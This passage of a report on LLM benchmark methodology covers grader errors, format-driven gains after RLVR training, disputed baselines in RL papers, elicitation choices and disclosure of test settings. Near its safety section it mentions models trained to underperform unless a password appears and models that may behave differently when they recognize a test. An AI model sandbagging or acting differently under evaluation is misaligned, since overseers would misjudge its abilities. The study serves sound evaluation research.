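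Rules can't reliably grade free answers on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so people graded responses from four models. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Removing the options also changed model rankings and lowered GPQA Diamond scores by more than 20 points, and the best of the 2025 models scored 60%. The extra grading step cost little, and models wrote shorter responses without options, so the total cost was often no higher than for multiple choice.

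The main objection is that many questions don't have a single correct answer without their options. For example, any energy difference well above 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ eV would be correct for the physics question about two quantum states. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that both human graders considered specific enough and that had a single correct answer. This left 126 questions from GPQA Diamond and 493 from MMLU-Pro, with a larger share from science and mathematics. With only 126 questions, a score of 60% from a single run has a standard error of 4.4 points.

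The human graders weren't experts in every subject and worked from the same answer keys as the matchers, so their agreement can't reveal errors in the keys. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could get undeserved credit from a matcher by giving vague answers or several answers at once. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that an unusually high score on answer matching alone would raise suspicion.

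### How grader errors change a score

Let *a* be the share of responses that are really correct, *m* the grader's miss rate and *f* its false-accept rate. The grader accepts a share 1 − *m* of the correct responses, which contributes *a*(1 − *m*) to the score. It also accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones, which contributes (1 − *a*)*f*. Adding the two gives:

observed accuracy = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

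The table applies this to the MATH-500 error rates that Gupta and Joshi cite, assuming these rates are the same for every model. The rule has *m* = 10.4% and *f* = 0, and the model grader has *m* = 16.2% and *f* = 33.6%.

| True accuracy | Score from the rule | Score from the model grader |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26.9% | 48.7% |
| 60% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 71.7% | 73.8% |
| 95% | 85.1% | 81.3% |

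For the model with 80% accuracy, the model grader correctly accepts 0.80 × 0.838 = 67.0% of all responses and mistakenly accepts another 0.20 × 0.336 = 6.7%, for a total of 73.8% (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). Wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted responses cancel out when *am* = (1 − *a*)*f*, which for this grader happens at a true accuracy of 67%. The grader inflates the scores of models below that accuracy and lowers the scores of models above it.

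Grader errors also shrink the differences between models. If two models have the same *m* and *f*, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *m* − *f*. A true gap of 10 points becomes 9.0 points with the rule and 5.0 with the model grader, but the better model still scores higher.

A grader can reverse the ranking of two models if it misses more of one model's correct answers than the other's. Suppose model A is 90% accurate but often writes its answers in unusual forms, so the grader misses 10% of its correct ones. Model B is 86% accurate, and the grader misses only 2% of its correct answers. If the grader never accepts a wrong answer, A scores 0.90 × 0.90 = 81.0% and B scores 0.86 × 0.98 = 84.3%, which puts B about 3.3 points ahead even though A is 4 points more accurate.

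Changing the grader has changed the order of leading models. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 4,181 olympiad-level problems and graded the same answers with Omni-Judge, a model built for this benchmark, and GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place under GPT-5 mini's grading. Overall scores for GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking barely changed. For the other three models, Omni-Judge gave scores 2.5 to 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini on the easiest problems and 6.7 to 12.0 points lower on the hardest.

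Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the graders disagreed. They excluded problems with faulty keys or wording and found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases, usually because it rejected answers equivalent to the key. In one case, the key was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) for i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 had simplified it to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. The two are equal (both give 4 when n = 3), but Omni-Judge rejected the answer because the expressions looked different.

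An evaluator who knows the error rates can correct the score by rearranging the formula, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes:

a = (observed accuracy − f) / (1 − m − f)

The miss and false-accept rates have to be estimated from responses that people have labeled, which adds uncertainty. With 100 correct responses in the sample, a miss rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 points. For a model with 90% accuracy and no false accepts, that error alone gives the corrected score a standard error of about 3 points, which is too large to confirm a two-point difference in scores.

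*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises evaluators to measure the judge's error rates separately for each model or justify using the same rates for different models. It warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

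## Apparent gains that come from answer format

Scoring two models with the same extractor favors whichever model writes its answers where the extractor searches for them. This matters most when researchers compare a model before and after training, because training may have changed where the model puts its answers.

Many reasoning models are trained through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several responses to a problem with a known answer, a program checks each one, and training makes the ones that pass more likely. The program has its own answer extractor, which often reads only a `\boxed{}` expression. A correct answer in an ordinary sentence gets no reward, so the model learns to use the box. The base model, the version before this training, often states its answers in prose.

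*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) illustrates the effect with a question about a runner's average speed. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ends with a sentence naming option B, 5 meters per second. A version trained on mathematics puts the letter B in a box instead. Both answers are correct, but an extractor that reads only boxed answers marks the base model wrong.

Small differences in answer format can produce a large apparent gain. Suppose a base model and its trained version each answer 60% of questions correctly, but the base model boxes half of its answers and the trained model boxes 90%. If correct and incorrect answers are equally likely to be boxed, an extractor that reads only boxed answers gives scores of 30% and 54%, a 24-point gap that comes entirely from formatting.

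Other extraction rules can also favor one model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scorer that treated the last option mentioned in a response as its answer. This penalized responses that gave an answer and then explained why the other options were wrong. On one test, the rule gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points.

### Measuring the format gain

Lyu's method separates better answers from better-placed ones, using stored outputs:

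1. Give both models the same questions and prompt, and save their responses.
2. Score the responses with an extractor from public code. The trained model's lead over its base model is the reported gain.
3. Score the same responses with a second extractor, which reads a stated answer whether it is in a box or in the text. The trained model's lead is now the gain in answers.
4. Subtract the second lead from the first. The difference is the format gain.

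format gain = reported gain − gain in answers

format share = format gain / reported gain

Lyu calls the second program the fixed extractor. For multiple-choice questions, it looks for a letter in a box, then after "the answer is", then after "Answer:", then alone on a line, and finally after "option" or "choice". If it finds no letter, the response counts as wrong, whichever model wrote it.

Lyu tested Qwen2.5-7B and its trained successor on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. The prompt asked for a single letter in a box. A box-only extractor reported a gain of 30.6 points, and the fixed extractor found 9.8. The format gain was therefore 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain. The other public extractors gave very different results on the same responses:

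| Extractor | Where it looks | Trained model's gain |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | Last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | Box, then stated answers in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line such as "Answer: B" | −1.8 |

Even the 9.8-point gain is probably an overestimate. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses, compared with 7 of the trained model's. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct answer in 43 of those 56, usually because the model had written out a whole option on its own line. Nearly all of the 30.6-point gain may therefore have come from answer format.

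### The result for four pairs of models

Lyu looked for released models trained with RLVR directly from a public base model. Four pairs of base and trained models, all with 7 billion parameters, showed a clear gain that the fixed extractor could measure. All four trained models came from the SimpleRL project, and three started from Qwen models and one from Mistral-7B. The benchmarks were MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. Researchers often take gains on such tests as evidence that training on mathematics also helps in other subjects.

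Lyu made 46 comparisons, each combining one pair of base and trained models, one benchmark, one prompt and one public extractor. The average reported gain was 22.5 points, compared with 4.0 points when measured with the fixed extractor. Pooled over all the comparisons, 82% of the reported gain came from format (95% interval 77% to 87%). Among responses in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 29.5% of those from base models contained a boxed answer, compared with 66.9% of those from trained models.

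The share varied with the prompt and the extractor. It was 86% with a prompt that didn't specify an answer format and 79% with one that asked for a boxed answer. It was 83% to 85% for the two extractors that read only boxed answers, but 56% for the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which can also find letters in the text. The 82% figure covers only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain. Including every comparison with a nonzero gain lowers it to 75%.

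Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so the study also included a check that did not rely on it. Two Claude models read 2,720 of the responses without the answer key or the names of the models that wrote them, and a third settled disagreements. By their readings, 77% of the reported gain came from format, compared with 82% by the fixed extractor. The readings matched the fixed extractor on 98.6% of the responses in which it had found a letter. They also recovered some answers it had missed, and these were correct more often for the trained models, which explains the lower share. The sample was too small to show whether the two shares really differ, and no person has checked the readings.

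### Where the effect was small or unclear

Lyu also tested a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, and found that format accounted for only 2.1% of the reported gain, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The 32B base model already boxed its answer in 99.2% of responses when the prompt asked for a box, which left training little room to improve that rate. The trained model used a box in only 14.8% of responses when the prompt didn't ask for one. Before running this test, Lyu had declared that if format accounted for less than 40% of the gain, the main finding would be limited to models of 7B and below. Because Lyu tested only one such pair, the smaller format share could be due to the model's size, the training method or the base model itself.

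The format gain was also close to zero for box-only extractors on free-form mathematics. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96% to 97% of the responses with a readable answer contained a box, both before and after training. In eight comparisons with clear gains, the average gain was 9.7 points with the box-only extractors and 9.6 with the fixed extractor. Some public extractors that can fall back on the last number gave smaller gains than the fixed extractor, so the choice of extractor can hide a real improvement as well as create a false one.

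The fixed extractor can also fail. In a trial with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions, the trained model scored 19 points below its base model because the extractor found an answer in only 53 of the trained model's responses, compared with 80 of the base model's. When it found an answer, accuracy was similar, at 73.8% for the base model and 75.5% for the trained model. Lyu excludes such cases by requiring that the extractor find an answer in at least half of each model's responses and that the two models' extraction rates be within 20 points of each other.

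All of these gains come from responses that Lyu generated with two prompts and a limit of 2,048 tokens, so they don't show how much of any published gain came from format. The SimpleRL-Zoo paper reports that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MMLU score by 18.6 points. On Lyu's responses from the same two models, with a prompt that asked for a box, the change was +31.8 points with a box-only extractor, +3.8 with the fixed extractor and −12.2 with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor. The SimpleRL-Zoo paper describes an evaluation script based on Qwen2.5-Math's code, so the box-only result is a poor guide to its procedure. Lyu also surveyed 18 model releases and found that 13 of their 17 sets of results on comparable tests came from generated text. Format gains could therefore occur in those 13 sets, but nobody has measured them.

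### Base models with scores that were too low

Concern about published gains predates Lyu's study. In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who later co-wrote the paper on answer matching, published *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. The essay compares the starting-model scores reported in seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers with scores from Qwen's official releases or from Hochlehnert and colleagues' standardized tests. Several of the seven papers reported large improvements from training with little or no outside feedback.

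In most of the papers, the starting model's score was well below the reference score. In several, even the trained model scored lower than the reference score for the untrained one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that better prompts, extractors and generation settings could produce such improvements without any training. A summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes, *Do Recent LLM-RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, lists an objection to each paper:

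| What the training rewarded | Main objection to the starting model's score |
|---|---|
| Random or incorrect answers | Far below the model's usual score |
| The model's confidence, measured by entropy | Low because the model didn't follow the required GSM8K format |
| Correct answers to a single problem | Unsuitable temperature, and different procedures before and after training |
| The model's "self-certainty" | No worked examples, and a poor output format |
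| A high probability for the reference answer | Temperature of zero, which Qwen3's documentation advises against |
| Low entropy, in a separate paper | Temperature too low |
| Agreement among the model's own answers | Below the usual score, perhaps because settings differed |

Answer format is only one of several suspected causes here, so the essay's argument is broader than Lyu's.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the best known of the seven papers. It reports large gains on MATH-500 after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including random ones. Graphcore Research's review, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, notes that the paper's first version started from a score of 49.4%, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%. The last column below shows how much of each gain would remain if the starting score were 64.3%.

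| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any response with a box | 65.8% | 16.4 | 1.5 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Incorrect answers | 74.0% | 24.6 | 9.7 |
| Correct answers | 78.2% | 28.8 | 13.9 |

Rewarding the model just for using a box raised its score about as much as applying the standardized procedure without any training. The other rewards still produced gains, and rewarding correct answers produced the largest.

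This adjustment assumes that a better evaluation procedure would help only the untrained model. A commenter on the essay pointed out that it might add 15 points to both scores, leaving the gain unchanged. Checking this would require testing both models in the same way. The essay's authors agreed that this would be ideal but said that, as far as they knew, none of the papers' trained models had been released. The commenter concluded that the essay showed the papers had too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false.

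The commenter also questioned the 64.3%, since Qwen's paper reported 55.4%. The authors replied that Qwen's figure was for the full MATH dataset and that two other papers had reported about 64% on MATH-500. Having two sources matters because Prabhu also coauthored the study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, so that study alone would not have been an independent check.

In June 2025, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, acknowledged that different prompts lead papers to report different starting scores, but said the team's findings held with several prompts. It also reported that using meaningless placeholder text as a prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

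Low starting scores are one possible explanation for the gains from random rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe three others, which remain in dispute: a quirk of the training algorithm may strengthen the model's existing behaviors, the model may already be strong at math, or it may have memorized test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

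Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, compared their confidence reward with a reward for correct format alone. The format reward raised scores in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but the confidence reward did better in 25 of them. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76.2% before training, 77.4% with the format reward and 82.3% with the confidence reward. Format therefore can't explain the whole gain. Except on GSM8K, however, they trained the models on the test questions (without the answers), so the results may not apply to new questions.

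Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%. They acknowledge that correcting the format may account for much of the gain from training on some examples, and for a similar share of the gain from training on a full dataset. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the same model before training. With that baseline and the same final score, the gain would be 21.9 points instead of 37.6.

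### Which gains survived retesting

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the kind of test the commenter had asked for on other released models. They scored each model and the model it was trained from with the same software, including an extractor and grader that can recognize equivalent mathematical expressions. They used each model's proper chat template and best sampling settings, and averaged the scores over repeated runs. The table shows some of their results.

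| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B** | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| + Open-RS1 training | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| + STILL-3 training | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| + DeepScaleR training | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| + SimpleRL-Zoo training | 22.7% | 10.7% | 76.9% |
| + Oat-Zero training | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
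| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 3.3% | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| + SimpleRL-Zoo training | 14.0% | 4.3% | 77.9% |
| + Open-Reasoner-Zero training | 19.7% | 15.7% | 83.9% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | 12.3% | 7.3% | 77.1% |
| + OpenThinker training | 30.5% | 26.0% | 88.3% |

Reinforcement learning added little to most of the models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Only DeepScaleR clearly improved across the benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues count STILL-3 among the models that did not, although its 6-point gain on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors. Its gain on AIME 2025 was only 1.7 points, well within the noise.

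Gains over base models held up better. SimpleRL-Zoo training added about 13 points on MATH-500 to both 7B Qwen models. Lyu's study, which included these two pairs, also found real gains in mathematics. The same training can therefore produce real improvement on the kind of problem it used, but mostly format gains on other kinds.

Some improvements on AIME 2024 didn't carry over to AIME 2025. Oat-Zero training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 7.3 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.1 on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting to older tests.

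Supervised fine-tuning, which here trained models to imitate solutions written by stronger reasoning models, produced the most consistent gains. OpenThinker, for example, scored more than 18 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on both AIME tests. Among the models trained with reinforcement learning, only Open-Reasoner-Zero beat the corresponding instruction-tuned model by a large margin on most of the benchmarks.

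A standardized procedure can still underestimate a base model. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 3.3% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 57.5% for its instruction-tuned version. In Lyu's tests, the same base model kept generating until it reached the token limit on 98.7% of multiple-choice questions. If it did so on MATH-500 too, the 3.3% is a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

### When learning the format is an improvement

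Defenders of these training methods can reply that following an answer format is a useful skill. Software that reads a model's output may need the answer in a particular place. People also benefit when a model that used to ramble starts giving clear answers.

Lyu's early trial on MMLU, which used a different prompt from the main study, shows this second benefit. The fixed extractor found no readable answer in 45% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses before training and 24% after. When it did find an answer, accuracy was almost the same before and after training, at 55.8% and 56.7%. The trained model was more likely to give an answer at all, so the higher score under the fixed extractor reflected a real improvement. The format share in this trial was only 31%.

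The reply is much weaker when the prompt doesn't ask for the format. If the prompt doesn't ask for a boxed answer, a base model that writes "The correct answer is B" has fully answered the question. The reply also doesn't support claims about knowledge or reasoning. If a model's MMLU score rises after training on mathematics because it puts more of its answers in boxes, the increase doesn't show that it learned any history or biology.

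Base models pose a further difficulty because they learn only to continue text plausibly. *Position* (2025), a paper on testing their reasoning, describes one that continued a question with a wrong answer, followed by an explanation of why it was wrong. An extractor would record the wrong answer as the model's choice and ignore the explanation.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, tested whether models learn to follow format instructions in general or only learn to use the rewarded format. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for correct boxed answers to GSM8K problems, then asked it to put its answers after four hash signs instead. Before training, the model followed this instruction in 95% of its responses. Training lowered that rate by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs and raised it by 2.5 points in the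 fifth. Nearly all the responses without the hash signs used a box. In those four runs, training made the model worse at following a format instruction, but a test that asked for boxed answers would not have shown this.

Such losses don't always occur. Chang and colleagues found almost no interference when they trained another model, OLMo-2, with two structured formats that it already followed more than 97% of the time.

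They also measured how much of a gain came from format, using the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. After training that required hash signs before the answer, its GSM8K score rose by 64.3 points with an extractor that accepted only answers after that marker, but by 4.6 points with one that could fall back on the last number. Much of the larger gain was possible without training. Rewording the prompt raised the untrained model's strict score from 11.1% to 54.4%, and adding one worked example raised it to 55.5%.

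A model can write the answer marker and still put the wrong answer after it. Chang and colleagues gave 500 MATH-500 problems to a model trained to mark its answers with hash signs. In 67 responses, the model put the correct value in a box but a wrong one after the hash signs. In one of these, it worked out −50 but wrote 50 there.

Longer training can improve the answers as well as the format. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning mainly taught answer format in the first 15 steps. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) also found that format improved first when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A short period of training raised the share of responses in the required format from 9% to 53%, while the share with a correct answer in any format changed much less. When they resumed training for another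 2,000 steps, the share with a correct answer in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. By then, 98% of responses used the required format, and the strict score, which counts only correct answers in that format, was also 40.8%.

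## Choosing and reporting an elicitation procedure

An evaluator who compares several models can test them all in the same way or look for the settings that work best for each one. The two approaches can rank the same models differently, as in this invented example:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Best prompt for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78% | 84% | 84% |
| Model B | 81% | 80% | 81% |
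| Result | B leads by 3 points | A leads by 4 points | A leads by 3 points |

All three results are correct, but a reader who sees only one can't tell how much it depends on the prompt.

### The same procedure or the best one for each model

A common procedure uses the same prompt, reasoning effort, token limit and scoring for every model. Its main advantage is that a score gap too large to be chance must come from how the models respond to that procedure. Other evaluators can also repeat the test, and nobody has to decide how much tuning each model deserves.

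However, testing every model the same way isn't always fair. In Westerhoff and colleagues' tests, described earlier, two Qwen models scored within a point of each other with one prompt and about 30 points apart with another. The interface used to send requests can also favor one model. Epoch AI notes that the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the standard one that most providers support. An evaluator who used the standard interface for every model, for consistency, could badly underestimate MiniMax's model.

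Finding the best procedure for each model reduces this risk but adds the risk of tuning to the test. Suppose ten prompts are equally good for a model, and an evaluator runs each once on GPQA Diamond. If generation noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 3 points above the model's true average. Reporting that score would give the model an advantage over one tested with a single prompt.

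Running the winning prompt again removes the part of its score that came from lucky sampling. But the prompt may also happen to suit the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, and the evaluator can only guard against that by choosing the prompt on other questions, such as the 250 GPQA questions outside the Diamond subset. Tuning can also be unequal across models. A developer knows its own model best, so a table that compares that model's tuned score with competitors' default scores will probably favor the developer's model.

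For agentic tests, Epoch AI suggests choosing between the approaches according to the purpose of the test. It says a standard harness is usually enough to compare models, but assessing the most advanced capabilities requires leading products such as Claude Code. The same distinction applies to prompts, effort settings and token limits on a science test.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives similar advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, wrote it for independent evaluators. The guidance separates how models generate responses from how evaluators score them. Scoring should always be comparable, but how far to standardize generation depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

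An evaluator who uses the same extractor for every model also has to check that the extractor and grader are about equally accurate for each one. Scores aren't comparable if the extractor misses more of one model's answers than another's, as the box-only extractors did in Lyu's study.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend a compromise in which each model gets its own sampling settings and chat template, but the same software scores them all. This makes sense because few readers want to know which model does best at a temperature that suits only one of them. The settings still have to be tuned on questions separate from the test set, or at least with enough repeated runs that luck doesn't determine the choice.

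Evaluators can report their approach with a short label. Verma suggests calling a comparison "common-prompt" if every model received the same text and "native-template" if each used its own format.

### What a low score shows in a safety decision

Underestimating a model on a leaderboard lowers its rank by a few places. The consequences can be much worse when a developer or government uses the score to decide whether a model is safe to release. If a model solves few tasks in a hacking test, its developer might conclude that it needs no special safeguards, even though the model may have failed because it ran out of tokens, refused, or used the wrong answer format. Someone who fixed that problem after release would have a far more capable tool than the developer expected.

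The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, says that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Researchers who follow its checklist establish a baseline, run a pilot study, and keep test material out of the data they use for tuning. They also find and fix gross failures, and report both the techniques that helped and those that didn't.

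How reassuring a failed test should be depends on how good the procedure is at revealing the ability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes this with two probabilities. The first, q₁, is the chance that the procedure produces a success if the model has the ability. The second, q₀, is the chance that it produces an apparent success if the model lacks the ability, for example through guessing or a lenient grader. By Bayes' rule, a failed test multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by:

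(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, and q₀ is 5%. After a failed test, the probability depends on q₁ as follows:

| Chance of revealing an ability the model has (q₁) | Probability that the model has the ability after a failed test |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 30% | 42% |
| 5% | 50% |

The evidence a failure provides depends on q₁, the probability that a model with the ability succeeds under the procedure, and q₀, the probability that a model without it succeeds. Under a strong procedure, failure is good evidence that the model lacks the ability. If q₁ is 30%, failure barely changes the estimate of whether the model has the ability, and if q₁ equals q₀, failure provides no evidence.

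The evaluator can't learn q₁ from the failed test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the ability and recording how often the procedure reveals it. Evaluators can create such a model by training a capable one to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, then test whether the procedure can recover the ability without the password. Few evaluations report this success rate. When they do, the rate may be too high for the model being tested, which may behave differently if it recognizes the test.

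### How far more computation can raise a score

Limiting tokens is one of the easiest ways to underestimate a model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with far more tokens than usual. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and the software summarized earlier work when a run grew too long. The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget for the whole attempt above its usual level.

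| Benchmark | Usual budget | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

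A larger budget therefore raises scores a great deal on some tests and hardly at all on others. The two large gains are also uncertain, because they varied widely between models and the FrontierMath set contained only 12 problems.

These gains don't measure ordinary pass@1 either. On the benchmarks scored as right or wrong, a run earned full credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if a later one was wrong. In half of the runs, the software also showed the model whether each submission was correct. Without that feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points instead of 15.5. A user with no way to check answers would probably see a smaller benefit.

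Token budgets can also change how fast AI appears to be advancing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the most advanced models, the estimated horizon on cybersecurity tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in the horizon was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

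If a model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, AISI describes that score as a lower bound on what the model can do. It now tests models at several budgets and is working to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which extra computation no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. A curve that levels off is better evidence of a limit than a single low score, but it isn't proof, because another prompt, tool or way of dividing the tokens might work better. McFadyen and colleagues point out that even a setup shared by all models may fail to bring out everything they can do.

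*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on AI used for cyberattacks, argues that developers should publish every capability result as a lower bound, along with the test conditions. It adds that outside groups need the resources to try methods the developer didn't. Treating results as lower bounds is a sensible default for safety decisions, but a score is a lower bound only if nothing has inflated it. Lucky guesses, memorized questions, a lenient grader or a prompt tuned on the test can raise a score above the model's real ability.

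The strongest possible elicitation is not always the right choice either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to match the conditions of real use when they want to know how a model will perform in a product. AISI notes that attackers differ in skill and resources. A safety evaluation may therefore need one result for an amateur using default settings and another for a well-funded team.

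### The argument for disclosure

Since different purposes call for different procedures, readers need to know which one produced a score. The argument for disclosing it has five premises:

1. A benchmark score depends on the elicitation procedure, extractor and grader as well as the model.
2. People use scores to compare models and to judge what a model can or can't do.
3. They can't work out the procedure from the score.
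4. The evaluator knows the procedure and can record it cheaply.
5. Anyone who publishes a result for others to rely on should include what they need to interpret it, if doing so is cheap and harmless.

It follows that evaluators should publish the parts of the procedure that could change what a reader concludes.

The experiments in this report support the first premise, although the size of the effect varies greatly with the model and the test. Epoch AI could not explain the ten-point gap between its score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Anthropic's, which illustrates the third premise.

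The fifth premise is a value judgment. It applies most strongly to a developer that cites a score as evidence of safety, and less to a researcher sharing a rough result with colleagues. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, gives a reason to accept the premise more generally. It argues that a claim about a model's capabilities, made without details of the elicitation, is a claim about only one testing configuration.

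The conclusion is also limited. Disclosure doesn't make a bad procedure good, but it lets readers recognize one.

### Objections to disclosure

Evaluations are expensive, and independent testers often have small budgets. To save money, Epoch AI averaged four runs instead of the usual 8 to 32 when it compared providers.

This justifies running fewer tests, but not reporting them in less detail. Verma points out that recording a setting takes almost no computing time, whereas changing how a model runs to make its output repeatable can slow it down. Storing the responses also takes little space. Sixteen responses to each GPQA Diamond question, at an average of 12,500 tokens each, total about 40 million tokens, or roughly 160 megabytes of text.

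Cost can also lead evaluators to use only some of a benchmark's questions. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, call this rational, since running a full agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars per model. It becomes a problem when evaluators don't disclose it, which they can do at no extra cost by stating the number of questions they used.

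Evaluators have strong reasons to withhold some test material. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, and publishing model responses can reveal the questions too, because responses often repeat them. In a safety evaluation, a prompt that elicits a dangerous ability could also help an attacker.

They don't justify withholding the effort setting, token limit, truncation rate or number of attempts. An evaluator can also publish a hash of the stored outputs, which is a short code calculated from a file. Almost any change to the file produces a different code, so an auditor who receives the outputs in private can use the hash to check whether they are the ones behind the published score.

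Confidentiality may also affect which provider an evaluator uses. Epoch AI notes that the developer of an open-weight model often provides weaker data security than other companies hosting it, so evaluators may avoid the developer's service for private tests. Since the same model can score differently depending on the provider, the provider's name belongs in the report.

One objection is that nobody reads long reporting forms, and past experience supports it. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation Cards* that developers have not widely adopted documentation that requires filling in new forms by hand. Their interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists also showed that different readers need different amounts of detail.

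They propose software that collects the information from existing records and displays it in two ways. A researcher sees the name of each missing setting, while a policymaker sees a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The harness already holds most of the settings, so it can write them to a file automatically. Verma suggests that the software reject any run whose record lacks a required field.

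The file can be as long as necessary if the published summary is short. Verma's full record includes graphics drivers, memory settings and software versions, which few leaderboard readers need but which can matter when two evaluators try to explain a difference in their results. Verma couldn't identify the exact version of one compressed model in the book because the experiment notes didn't include it.

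Sensible prompts seem to make little difference to modern reasoning models' scores on GPQA Diamond, so printing the wording of every prompt might seem pointless.

The objection is partly right, because prompt wording can go in an appendix when the model is strong and the benchmark is simple. But readers can't assume a procedure was sensible if they know nothing about it, and some choices still matter for the strongest models. For example, the treatment of refusals greatly changed Claude Fable 5's score. When leading models are less than a point apart, small effects can change their ranking.

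### What evaluators disclose now

Reuel and colleagues built the largest survey of current practice, with 101,843 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, then checked whether the records contained the minimum needed to repeat each test. For ordinary benchmarks, that minimum was only the temperature and the token limit. The website for the project, EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, has since published figures for a larger collection:

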